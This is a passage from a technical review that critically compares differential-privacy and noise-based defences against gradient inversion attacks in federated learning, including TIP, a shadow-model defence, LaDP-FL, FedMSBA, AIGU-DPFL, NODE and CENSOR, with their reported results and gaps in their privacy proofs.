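| CIFAR-100 | Cosine | 14.10 | 8.20 | 7.93 | 8.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | GIFD | 21.39 | 9.40 | 10.3 | 10.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Cosine | 12.20 | 6.73 | 6.77 | 6.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GIFD | 14.31 | 8.67 | 8.63 | 9.09 |

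TIP protected slightly less than uniform noise did in every row of the table, by 0.2 to 1.3 decibels, although Wang and Su write that it sometimes did better on this measure. Each score averages only ten images, which they chose as representative, so the table does not show how well TIP protects the most exposed images.

Wang and Su describe TIP's accuracy as comparable to that of an undefended model, but their evidence is thin. They show accuracy only as a training curve for CIFAR-10, where TIP stays above uniform noise. On the same dataset, heat maps from the TIP model had an SSIM of 0.99 with those from the undefended model, compared with 0.35 for uniform noise. The noise therefore barely changed which regions the network relied on, even though TIP added it to the most important channels.

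Wang and Su say they will discuss computing overhead but give no figures. The overhead should be small. With CIFAR-10 divided equally among 100 clients, each has 500 images and processes 1,000 per round, so scoring ten sample images, one per class, adds roughly 1% to the computation. With 100 classes, scoring adds about 10%.

### Fewer noisy weights or better-chosen ones?

TIP adds noise to a tenth of the convolutional channels, so it should harm the model less than noise of the same strength on every channel, whichever tenth it chooses. Testing whether the choice of channels matters would require a comparison with a random tenth, which Wang and Su did not run.

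Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Privacy Protection and Interpretability in Federated Learning*, ran that kind of test on a forerunner of AGP. They also used Grad-CAM to rank weights in a ResNet-18, but put the noise on the least important ones. In eight of the network's layers, they added noise to only 25% of the weights, choosing them either by rank or at random. The other layers received noise everywhere. Accuracy with data spread evenly over the clients was:

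| Dataset | No noise | Noise on all weights | Random 25% | Least important 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.71% | 86.08% | 91.39% | 91.77% |
| Blood cells | 92.00% | 50.77% | 62.62% | 69.67% |
| Animals | 69.92% | 53.10% | 58.43% | 59.07% |

Most of the improvement came from adding noise to fewer weights. Choosing those weights at random achieved 93% of the improvement on MNIST, 89% on the animal pictures and 63% on the blood cells. Choosing them by rank made a clear difference only for the blood cells.

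The case for ranking is even weaker for TIP, because TIP adds noise to the weights that Li and colleagues tried to protect from it. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) describes another method, the Adaptive Laplace Mechanism, that also adds less noise to the features that contribute most to a prediction. TIP's choice makes sense only if the important channels are also the ones that leak private information.

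### Importance is not the same as leakage

A channel's Grad-CAM score is related to how much its gradient reveals. If no class score responds to a channel at any position, the gradient of its kernel is zero and reveals nothing. But Grad-CAM averages the responses over positions, so positive and negative responses can cancel out. TIP also ranks channels by the signed score, so channels that give strong evidence against a class rank last.

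The following calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. It assumes that the loss depends on a single class score and that the layer's output errors stay fixed when the image changes slightly. The squared input sensitivity of a kernel's weights is then proportional to the sum of the squared responses.

| Channel | Response of the class score at four positions | Grad-CAM score | Sum of squared responses |
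|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

TIP would add noise to channel A first, although B's squared sensitivity is 25 times as large and C's about six times.

Grad-CAM is also less reliable in the early layers. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it for the last convolutional layers and found that it was much worse at telling classes apart in shallower ones. TIP applies it to all 17 convolutional layers, including the earliest.

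TIP adds no noise to the final fully connected layer. Mo and colleagues found the most leakage in fully connected layers, but their networks had several of them. ResNet-18 has only one, which receives a summary of 512 features, so it probably reveals less.

The unperturbed channels are a more serious problem. TIP adds no noise to around 10 million of the roughly 11 million entries in a ResNet-18 update, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. An attacker could drop the noisy kernels and match the remaining entries, as Balunović and colleagues did when they dropped Soteria's defended layer. The noisy kernels may be easy to find because their noise is far larger than a normal update.

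The cosine attack and GIFD compare whole updates, so noise in a tenth of the channels can obscure the signal in the other nine-tenths. TIP's low PSNR scores may therefore depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence, and Wang and Su did not test an attacker who knew about it.

### A shadow attacker on each client

*Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, by Jiang, Ma and Yang, describes a defence in which each client simulates an attack on its own data, identifies which parts of each image the attack recovers and adds noise there. The client therefore does not need to infer leakage from importance.

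The simulated attacker, or shadow model, is an image generator called StyleGAN3. Before federated training starts, the generator learns from a public dataset of similar images. For each private image, the client then finds a generator input that produces an image with the same overall structure but little detail.

In the early rounds, the client runs a trial training step to find the gradient it would send. It then adjusts the generator until the generated picture produces a similar gradient. A further term pulls the picture directly towards the private image to speed this up. A real attacker doesn't have that image, so the shadow attack can recover areas that a real attack would miss.

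The client compares the shadow model's picture with the original, pixel by pixel, and adds stronger noise where the error is small. Histogram equalisation spreads the noise more evenly so that it does not all fall on a few easily recovered spots. The client then runs Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, to find the 30% of pixels that matter most to the diagnosis, and reduces the noise there.

The noise also grows over training, because an attacker who uses batch normalisation statistics benefits as those statistics become more accurate. At the published settings, the peak noise rises from about 19% of the image's largest pixel value to about 52%. Outpost instead perturbs fewer steps as local training goes on.

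Finally, the client trains on the noisy image and uploads the result. Every gradient component then comes from that noisy image, so an attacker gains nothing by ignoring a layer or channel, and even a perfect reconstruction would return the noisy image.

An attacker could still try to remove the noise. The published formulas contain no random draw, so the noise is computed from the image, the shadow model and the heat map. Jiang and colleagues say it is difficult to reverse unless the attacker knows the mapping in advance, as an adaptive attacker would.

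### Results on medical images

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 on chest X-rays with nine clients for 100 rounds. They used two attacks, one that searches for the image directly and one that uses an image generator in its search. F1 measures diagnostic performance from 0 to 1, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Defence | F1 | PSNR, generator attack | SSIM, generator attack | PSNR, direct search | SSIM, direct search |
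|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 15.09 | 0.486 | 17.05 | 0.531 |
| Differential privacy | 0.860 | 14.95 | 0.464 | 17.20 | 0.531 |
| Soteria | 0.973 | 15.05 | 0.490 | 16.98 | 0.529 |
| Outpost | 0.972 | 15.16 | 0.491 | 17.35 | 0.520 |
| Shadow model | 0.967 | 11.36 | 0.286 | 17.10 | 0.384 |

The shadow model was the only defence here that clearly reduced the generator attack's scores, but it also lowered F1 by 0.011. Against the direct search, it lowered SSIM but left PSNR unchanged. On EyePACS's colour photographs of the retina, it lowered the generator attack's PSNR from 12.71 to 9.93, while F1 fell from 0.870 to 0.861. Outpost had almost no effect on the X-rays, which fits the expectation that it adds little noise to a pre-trained network.

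PSNR may overstate how well this defence works, since brightening a whole picture by a quarter of the brightness scale gives a PSNR of 12 decibels without hiding anything. Jiang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, checking how often the training image closest to a reconstruction was the true original. This happened for 1.9% of reconstructions without a defence and 0.6% with the shadow model. The original was among the five closest images for 5.8% of reconstructions without a defence and 4.3% with the shadow model, while simple gradient pruning did slightly better at 4.2%.

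To check whether targeting the noise helped, Jiang and colleagues also tried adding uniform noise to the images. On the X-rays, weak uniform noise gave an F1 of 0.953 and a PSNR of 14.92 under the generator attack, both worse than the shadow model's. Strong uniform noise reduced F1 to 0.867. It hid structure better than the shadow model, with an SSIM of 0.204, but its PSNR was higher, at 13.32.

Using the heat map to reduce noise in diagnostically important areas preserved accuracy with little loss of protection. Without the map, F1 fell from 0.967 to 0.946, while PSNR fell only from 11.36 to 11.14 (lower PSNR means better protection).

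Training on EyePACS took an average of 721 seconds per round with the shadow model, 566 without a defence, 705 with Outpost and 1,581 with Soteria. The shadow model's overhead averages 27%, but it is higher in the early rounds because the client stops updating the shadow model after round 20. If those updates account for all the extra time, each of the first 20 rounds takes about 1,340 seconds. The averages exclude the generator's initial training. Updating the shadow model until round 60 lowered the most exposed client's PSNR from 12.0 to 9.8 but took almost twice as long.

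The defence worked less well in other settings. A client with a single image got weaker protection because the shadow model overfitted to that image. For prostate scans, where the network outlines the organ, the defence hardly changed PSNR under either attack.

In a face recognition test on photographs of ten people, the defence reduced F1 from 0.916 to 0.791 but lowered the generator attack's SSIM only from 0.285 to 0.267. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to noise on the features that the network needs to recognise a face. Those features also identify the person, so leaving them free of noise to preserve accuracy would expose what the client wants to hide.

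## LaDP-FL: varying the noise by layer under differential privacy

None of the defences described so far has a differential privacy guarantee, not even TIP, which uses the DP noise formula. Uneven noise can satisfy differential privacy if every component a client sends has noise added to it and the placement of the noise doesn't reveal private data. LaDP-FL, a 2026 defence that varies the noise by layer, has a DP proof, but the proof doesn't account for how LaDP-FL chooses its layers and noise levels.

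### The arithmetic of uneven noise

Suppose a client splits its gradient into blocks, such as layers. It clips each record's contribution to block $l$ to length $C_l$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s_l$. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, show how to treat all the blocks as a single release. If the client divides each block by its own noise level, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and one record can change the rescaled gradient by at most

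$$\mu = \sqrt{\sum_l \left(\frac{C_l}{s_l}\right)^2} .$$

Scaling the blocks back afterwards doesn't affect privacy, because it uses no private data.

A larger $\mu$ means a weaker guarantee. In the worst case, deciding whether the data include a particular record is as hard as deciding which of two bell curves a number came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are $\mu$ apart. The table gives $\mu$ for two blocks clipped to length 1, along with the best possible success rate for an attacker who would otherwise be right half the time:

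| Noise on the two blocks | $\mu$ | Attacker's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 4 and 1.51 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 4 and 1 | 1.03 | 70% |
| 4 and 0 | Infinite | 100% |

Doubling the noise on one block lets the client reduce the noise on the other only from 2 to 1.51. If the client didn't send the first block, the second would still need noise of 1.41. If the client sends one block without noise, there is no privacy guarantee, however much noise it adds to the other.

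The squares of $\mu$ also add up over rounds. If $\mu$ is 0.71 in each round, it reaches 7.1 after 100 rounds, and the attacker's best success rate is above 99.9%. The privacy loss grows more slowly if each round uses a small random sample of the data and the attacker doesn't know which records were sampled.

Dividing the gradient into many blocks also weakens the privacy guarantee. According to *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), clipping $L$ layers separately weakens it as much as dividing the noise by $\sqrt{L}$, so using 16 layers is equivalent to cutting the noise to a quarter.

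Uneven noise can still help because layers differ in size. Suppose one layer has 100 weights and another has 10,000, and both are clipped to length 1. Uniform noise with a variance of 2 per weight gives $\mu = 1$ and a total variance of 20,200. Variances of 11 per weight on the small layer and 1.1 on the large one give the same $\mu$ with a total of 12,100, which is 40% less. *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this allocation, setting the variance in proportion to $C_l^2/\sqrt{d_l}$ for a layer with $d_l$ weights.

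In their federated tests, 500 clients trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with $\varepsilon = 3$. The accuracy figures were:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One clipping bound for the whole update, uniform noise | 95.20% | 77.89% |
| Equal bounds for each layer, uniform noise | 93.85% | 76.31% |
| Equal bounds for each layer, uneven noise | 94.86% | 77.16% |
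| Bounds taken from private data, uneven noise | 95.42% | 78.95% |

Varying the noise by layer recovered most of the accuracy lost by clipping each layer separately, but it beat ordinary DP only when the clipping bounds came from private data. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the version using private data has no formal privacy guarantee. On MNIST, it beat ordinary DP by 0.22 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

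Their rule depends on each layer's size and clipping bound, not on how much the layer reveals about an image. A client that also wants to use input sensitivity has to measure it on private data.

### The cost of choosing from private data

Suppose a client's clipped gradients add up to $(5.0, 4.9)$ and the client keeps only the larger entry, leaving $(5.0, 0)$. With one more record, whose gradient is $(0, 0.2)$, the sum would be $(5.0, 5.1)$ and the client would keep $(0, 5.1)$. The extra gradient has length 0.2, but it moves the result by about 7.1. If the client adds noise only to the entry it keeps, anyone who sees the result can tell the two datasets apart by the position of the zero.

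*Rate-Privacy-Storage Tradeoff in Federated Learning with Top r Sparsification* (2022) warns that the positions of the entries a client sends leak private information. A client can hide them by adding noise to the ranking, but this uses a lot of the privacy budget. *sqSGD* (2022) considers adding Laplace noise of scale $2Uk/\varepsilon$ to every entry, where $U$ bounds the size of an entry and $k$ is the number of entries to keep. For $k = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise scale is 2,000 times the largest possible entry, so the ranking is close to random. *sqSGD* picks entries at random instead, which uses no budget.

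Estimating a few numbers per layer uses far less of the privacy budget. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) estimates a clipping threshold for each of $K$ layers using a fraction $K\sigma^2/(4\sigma_b^2)$ of the budget, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier for the gradients and $\sigma_b$ is the noise level for the estimates. With 20 layers, $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma_b = 10$, this fraction is 5%, and the gradients need about 2.6% more noise to stay within the total budget. A layer-wise defence could therefore adapt to private data with only modestly more noise if its designers reserved part of the budget for the estimates.

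A client can also rank coordinates using gradients that already have DP noise on them. Anything it calculates from those gradients alone uses no more of the privacy budget. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) uses this approach in TP-TopK, a method for training on centrally held data. TP-TopK starts with ordinary DP-SGD, scores each coordinate by its average squared noisy gradient minus the noise variance, and then trains only the highest-scoring coordinates. The rest receive neither updates nor noise. Both stages count towards the privacy budget, so the privacy proof covers the selection.

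Zhang and Xie also tested a random selection of the same size. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| $\varepsilon$ for the whole run | All coordinates | Random selection | Highest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.20% | 63.18% | 64.41% |
| 3 | 60.80% | 69.67% | 71.05% |
| 8 | 68.45% | 72.33% | 72.82% |

Almost 90% of the improvement came from training fewer coordinates, and the rest from choosing them well. The Grad-CAM experiment that added noise to a random quarter of the weights had a similar result on pictures of digits and animals.

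### How LaDP-FL sets its noise

*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a client's model after local training. The client first trains for $E$ passes at learning rate $\eta$, clipping its gradients to norm $G_c$. It then adds noise to each layer whose weights have a norm of at least a threshold $R$, and sends the other layers unchanged. Li and colleagues reason that layers with small weights matter little to predictions and so reveal little useful information to an attacker.

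For each selected layer, the client compares its new weights $w_l$ with the weights $w_l^{g}$ in the shared global model. It passes both lists through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, and calculates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score and the noise level are

$$P_l = \min\!\big(\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{softmax}(w_l)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(w_l^{g})),\, B\big), \qquad s_l = \frac{c\,\Delta}{\varepsilon P_l}, \qquad \Delta = 2\eta E G_c ,$$

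where $B$ is an upper limit on the score and $c$ is a constant from the proof.

LaDP-FL adds the most noise to the layers that training has changed least. If the global weights are $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the client's are $(0.3, 0.1)$, the divergence is about 0.0012, and it rises to about 0.0049 if the client's are $(0.4, 0.1)$. Doubling the change in a layer roughly quadruples the divergence and so cuts the layer's noise to about a quarter, unless the score has reached its limit.

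This choice follows from an unusual assumption about the attacker. Li and colleagues trust the server completely and defend against a curious client, who sees only the global model. They argue that a local layer is easier to infer when it closely resembles the global one. But a curious server sees each client's model directly. The rule seems to be the reverse of what is needed against that attacker, because the layers that changed the most probably reveal the most about the client's data.

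### Gaps in the privacy proof

The proof shows that one round satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if $c$ is large enough. The required $c$ is proportional to $B$, and no score can exceed $B$, so the noise on a selected layer never falls below a fixed minimum. Because the client clips the whole gradient, LaDP-FL also avoids the $\sqrt{L}$ penalty of clipping each layer separately.

However, layers below the threshold receive no noise, as in the last row of the two-block table. One such layer is enough to remove the guarantee. The threshold test also uses the client's private weights, so the choice of which layers receive noise can reveal private information.

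The noise levels also depend on private weights, so the amount of noise can reveal information even when it exceeds the minimum. When noise dominates a layer of 36,864 weights, an observer can estimate the noise's standard deviation to within about 0.4% from the spread of the values. If the observer knows the settings and the score is below its limit, the estimate reveals how far training moved the layer. Two datasets that differ in one record can lead to different noise levels, but the proof treats those levels as if the client had fixed them in advance.

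The formula for $c$ also allows too little noise when $\delta$ is small. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, it allows about half as much as the standard Gaussian formula. With that much noise, the exact $\delta$ is about 0.0006, more than 50 times the target. The constant is large enough at the $\delta$ of 0.02 that Li and colleagues used in their experiments.

But a $\delta$ of 0.02 is very weak. A procedure that published each record in full with 2% probability would satisfy it. For a client with 500 images, such a procedure would publish ten images per round on average.

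The theorem covers one round, but the experiments ran for 400. With a tenth of the clients active at a time, each took part in about 40 rounds. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ per round, the losses add up to $\varepsilon = 20$ and $\delta = 0.8$. Li and colleagues multiply their totals by the fraction of the data in one batch, about a tenth here, but their clients used every image in every round, so this reduction doesn't apply. A tighter calculation is more favourable. If every layer had the minimum noise and the levels were fixed, $\mu$ would be about 0.33 per round and 2.1 after 40 rounds, which would limit the attacker's success rate to 85%.

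### LaDP-FL's results

Li and colleagues simulated 100 clients, each making two passes over its data in batches of 50. They compared LaDP-FL with uniform DP noise and with several methods that adjust the noise for the model as a whole. The closest competitor was one they call AdapLDP. Test accuracy was:

| Network and dataset | $\varepsilon$ per round | Uniform DP | AdapLDP | LaDP-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
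| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 58.35% | 73.90% | 77.82% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 70.59% | 88.39% | 90.06% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 10.13% | 38.47% | 41.75% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 41.20% | 60.43% | 61.77% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 63.19% | 76.49% | 75.36% |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 1.23% | 12.04% | 15.69% |

The paper's headline claim is that LaDP-FL improves accuracy by 103% on average. That figure is an average of relative improvements, so it depends mostly on runs where a competing method learned almost nothing. An increase in accuracy from 1.23% to 15.69%, for example, counts as a 1,176% improvement.

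Lower noise doesn't seem to explain most of LaDP-FL's advantage over uniform DP. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Li and colleagues report a total noise of 51,658 for LaDP-FL, 203,968 for uniform DP and 217,344 for AdapLDP. AdapLDP added slightly more noise than uniform DP, yet its accuracy was within two points of LaDP-FL's.

The noise totals also seem far too small for the published formula. The learning rate was 0.1 and the clipping length was 20, so $\Delta = 2 \times 0.1 \times 2 \times 20 = 8$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the minimum noise then has a standard deviation of about 24 on every weight in a selected layer. On a single layer of 36,864 weights, that noise would have a length of about 4,700, but the reported total works out at about 129 per round, if it is the sum of each round's noise. Averaging ten clients would only reduce the standard deviation to about 8. Most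 weights in such a network are well below 1, so it is hard to see how the model could reach 90% accuracy with that much noise.

The formula for $\Delta$ also allows for only one training step per pass, but a client with 500 images in batches of 50 takes ten. Correcting this would make the minimum noise ten times stronger, so the accuracy figures probably come from runs with much weaker privacy than the stated $\varepsilon$.

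LaDP-FL took on average 16% longer to run than uniform DP for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 11% longer for the small network on CIFAR-100. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ResNet-18 run took 26.7 hours instead of 22.8. This overhead is far smaller than Soteria's because calculating the scores needs only the weights.

The attack test didn't involve gradient inversion. A curious client, which had no images of one class, used the global model to train an image generator and tried to produce pictures of that class. Li and colleagues scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the generated pictures with real ones as a group. A higher FID means better protection:

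| Missing class | $\varepsilon$ per round | No defence | Uniform DP | LaDP-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.2 | 52.77 | 144.62 | 147.22 |
| Birds | 0.5 | 52.77 | 76.68 | 94.82 |
| Digit 5 | 0.2 | 24.35 | 83.06 | 93.77 |
| Digit 5 | 0.5 | 24.35 | 49.14 | 72.48 |

LaDP-FL scored better than uniform DP in every row, but these scores can't confirm that it protects individual images. A generator can draw a convincing bird without having copied anyone's photograph, because it has learned what birds look like, which any useful classifier must also learn. The team didn't test whether a curious server could reconstruct individual images.

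### Dividing a budget among layers: FedMSBA

FedMSBA, which Shi, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Privacy-Preserving Rényi Layer-wise Budget Allocation against Gradient Leakage for Federated Learning*, does defend against reconstruction from shared gradients. It uses Rényi differential privacy, a form of accounting in which the losses from separately noised layers add up. At order $\alpha$, a parameter of the accounting, layer $l$ uses

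$$R_l = \frac{\alpha\, C_l^2}{2 s_l^2}$$

of the budget. Giving a layer half as large a share therefore means multiplying its noise by 1.41.

The addition is valid for any division of the budget that the client fixes in advance or calculates from noisy outputs. If the client calculates the division from clean gradients, the resulting privacy loss must count towards the same budget. FedMSBA also uses a "modified sensitivity", which must still bound the effect of every possible record. A value measured only on the client's current data would not guarantee that bound. Whether the proof covers FedMSBA's adaptive allocation depends on how the client divides the budget and sets the sensitivity, which the summary of the method does not specify.

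Shi and colleagues report about 2% better accuracy and 5% better privacy protection than earlier defences. They also report that performance hardly changes with $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$, which they present as a strength. This is surprising because, under the standard formula, cutting $\varepsilon$ to a tenth makes the noise ten times as strong. If accuracy and protection both stay the same across a wide range of privacy budgets, something other than the budget may determine the noise.

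*FedRE* (2025) describes a related design that scores each layer by how much sensitive information it leaks and divides $\varepsilon$ among the layers accordingly. Those scores need the same privacy accounting if they are computed from clean private data.

### Selecting coordinates: AIGU-DPFL

*AIGU-DPFL* (2026) selects individual gradient entries. At each training step, the client clips its gradients, keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and adds noise. The share it keeps grows during training, from 40% to 80% in the best CIFAR-10 setting.

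The noise level also changes, following

$$\sigma_t = \sigma_0 \tanh\!\left(\frac{\bar n_t}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\bar n_t$ is a running average of gradient lengths and $\lambda$ controls how soon the noise starts to fall. As the gradients shrink, so does the noise. Clients add noise to the lengths before sharing them, and the privacy accounting includes this cost.

The client chooses coordinates from clean gradients, and the accounting doesn't include the privacy loss from that choice. *AIGU-DPFL* argues that selection doesn't increase sensitivity because it happens after clipping, which would be true if the client had fixed the coordinates in advance. The earlier example, in which one small record switched the result from $(5.0, 0)$ to $(0, 5.1)$, is a counterexample to the argument. *AdaDPIGU* (Zhang and Xie, 2025), a centralised method with a similar name, avoids this problem by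 adding DP noise when it estimates which coordinates matter.

AIGU-DPFL reached 58.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a stated $\varepsilon$ of 4, compared with 56.51% for the best version with parts of the method removed. On Fashion-MNIST at the same $\varepsilon$, selecting coordinates improved accuracy by 2.28%. AIGU-DPFL also took 135 rounds to reach 70% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, about a third as many as a competitor that chose its coordinates using only public data. The two methods were not compared at equal privacy, because AIGU-DPFL chose its coordinates using private gradients and did not account for the resulting privacy loss. The experiments measured accuracy and overhead but included no attacks.

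Sending only selected coordinates also makes the method harder to combine with secure aggregation. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that the usual protocol would need every client to select the same positions, which is impractical when each client has different data.

### What a guarantee adds to reconstruction tests

A real DP guarantee also limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A successful attack can do harm even if nobody can reconstruct the record. In the Swedish heart-failure project, learning that someone's record was included would reveal a diagnosis. SSIM and PSNR scores do not measure this risk. Li and colleagues name membership inference as a threat to federated learning but did not test for it.

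The limit follows from the definition of DP. If an attacker wrongly identifies 1% of non-members as members, the share of members they correctly identify is at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 1\% + \delta$. With a negligible $\delta$, that is 1.65% for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and about 20% for $\varepsilon = 3$. For $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit at that false-alarm rate. These limits hold for any attack, whereas a reconstruction test covers only the attacks the researchers ran.

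The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each image is a record, a patient with 50 scans has much weaker protection than a patient with one. A guarantee for a client's whole contribution covers all the scans the client holds, but needs more noise.

Evidence on whether practical noise levels stop reconstruction is mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Really Protect Federated Learning From Gradient Leakage Attacks?* (2024) tested noise added by clients and noise added to the global update. With reasonable privacy settings, client noise stopped the existing attacks, and so did noise on the global update when combined with layer-by-layer clipping. Shallow models remained useful, but deeper ones such as ResNets could not reliably be both protected and accurate. The researchers then built clipping into the attack, which needed no extra information. The improved attack defeated the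 noise on the global update and weakened the protection from client noise.

Some of the apparent protection may therefore arise because the attacks don't account for the defence. In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues also found that existing attacks do much worse on noisy gradients, and designed an attack specifically for them.

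Many tests of attacks on noisy gradients use very little noise, so a successful attack doesn't always mean that a strong DP guarantee has failed. In the NL-SME experiments, the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, with gradients clipped to length 1. If the client added this noise to the average of ten gradients, one image could shift that average by 0.1, so $\mu$ was 2 for each step that used the image. Each image appeared in about 20 of the 100 steps, which brings $\mu$ to about 9. With $\mu$ that high, the guarantee allows an attacker to detect a record almost every time.

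Stronger noise gives a meaningful guarantee but makes a large model hard to train. McMahan and colleagues consider it reasonable in typical training to set the noise level about equal to the clipping length. If a client adds this much noise to each of ResNet-18's 11.2 million parameters, the noise is about 3,300 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows. Averaging 1,000 clients reduces the ratio to about 106. If a trusted server instead adds the noise once to the sum, the ratio is only 3.3, but that server sees every client's update without noise.

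## NODE: noise at right angles to the gradient

In NODE (Near Orthogonal Gradient Projection), the client chooses noise by direction instead of by component. It adds random noise at right angles to its gradient, and adds more when the gradient is longer. Ren and Zhang proposed NODE in November 2026 in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. They wanted the noise to hide the images but still let the model reach its best loss. They also state that NODE has the same privacy budget as DP-SGD, but the length of the gradient the client sends rules this out.

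### How a client builds the noise

The client starts with its gradient $g$ and draws a vector $\xi$ of Gaussian noise. It subtracts the part of $\xi$ that lies along $g$, rescales the rest and adds it to the gradient:

$$n = \xi - \frac{\langle \xi, g\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g, \qquad \tilde g = g + \lVert g\rVert \tan\theta\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}, \qquad \cos\theta = \alpha$$

The only setting is $\alpha$, the cosine between the true gradient and the one the client sends. The noise is 4.9 times as long as the true gradient at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 9.9 times as long at $\alpha = 0.1$.

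Suppose the gradient is $(0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5, and the client draws $(1, 0.5)$. The part of the draw along the gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so subtracting it leaves $(0.4, -0.3)$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the noise must have length 2.45, so the client scales this vector to $(1.96, -1.47)$. It adds the noise to the gradient and sends $(2.26, -1.07)$.

A model can learn from such a noisy gradient because each step contains the whole true gradient, while the noise points in a different direction each time and partly cancels out. If the true gradient stayed the same for 25 steps, the useful movement would add up to 25 gradient lengths and the noise to about 24.5.

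But the longer steps can overshoot where the loss curves upwards. Without a defence, the convergence theorem that Ren and Zhang use allows a learning rate of at most $1/l$, where $l$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. With NODE, the limit becomes $\alpha^2/l$, which is 25 times lower at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 100 times lower at $\alpha = 0.1$.

### Random noise is already almost perpendicular

In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, that is about 0.0003. If the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient, its component along the gradient is therefore about 0.0015 times the gradient's length, and removing it changes the step's movement along the gradient by about 0.15%.

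NODE is therefore almost the same as uniform noise with a standard deviation of $\lVert g\rVert\tan\theta/\sqrt{d}$ on every coordinate. It doesn't single out the components that reveal most about the images. It differs from ordinary uniform noise in that its strength scales with the length of the gradient.

Uniform noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.004 has a length of about 13.4 in this network. NODE at $\alpha = 0.2$ adds the same amount when the gradient has length 2.7, more when the gradient is longer and less when it is shorter. Gradients usually shrink as a model learns, so NODE's noise shrinks too, while fixed noise increasingly dominates the gradient. Ren and Zhang observed this effect with fixed noise, as the cosine between the true and noisy gradients fell during training.

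In the paper's theory, too, fixed noise leaves a gap between the final loss and the best possible loss, proportional to the variance of the noise. Noise proportional to the gradient disappears at the minimum and leaves no gap. But this result assumes the client uses the gradient over all the data. The gradient of a small batch usually isn't zero at the minimum, because individual images still pull the model in different directions, so NODE would keep adding noise there.

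Ren and Zhang didn't compare NODE with unprojected uniform noise of the same length. By the calculation above, the two would be nearly impossible to tell apart, so their results are evidence for scaling the noise with the gradient, not for placing it at right angles.

### CENSOR sends only a perpendicular vector

*CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, NDSS 2025), an earlier defence, has the client send a random vector perpendicular to its gradient instead of the gradient itself. For each layer, the client draws random noise, removes the part along that layer's gradient and scales the rest to the gradient's length. It makes 20 candidates, tests each on its local data and sends the one that gives the lowest loss. The team found that most attacks worked only early in training, so clients use CENSOR only at the start.

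In a footnote, Ren and Zhang report an error in an earlier perpendicular method, which their citation shows to be CENSOR. They say the error gives the sent gradient a positive cosine with the true one, and that training may fail once the error is corrected. They don't identify the error. The projection formula in CENSOR is correct as printed, but the algorithm allows a positive cosine in another way. It takes the true gradient as its first candidate and replaces it only if one of 20 perpendicular candidates lowers the loss. If none does, the client sends the true gradient unprotected.

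With a convex loss this would happen every time, because a step at right angles to the gradient can't lower a convex loss. Neural network losses aren't convex, so some candidates can succeed. The fallback may also explain why an attacker in CENSOR's own tests recovered some meaningful images with one or five candidates, but only noise with ten or 20. A single perpendicular vector should hide an image about as well as the best of 20, but with fewer candidates the client is more likely to fall back on the true gradient.

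Zhang and colleagues tested CENSOR on single images and an untrained ResNet-18. On ImageNet photographs, it lowered the PSNR of the generator-based attack GIFD from 21.4 decibels to 13.3. Gaussian noise lowered it to 18.2 and Soteria to 20.6. CIFAR-10 accuracy reached about 86% with or without CENSOR, but if clients used perpendicular gradients only in the first few of the 2,000 rounds, this is weak evidence of how those gradients affect accuracy.

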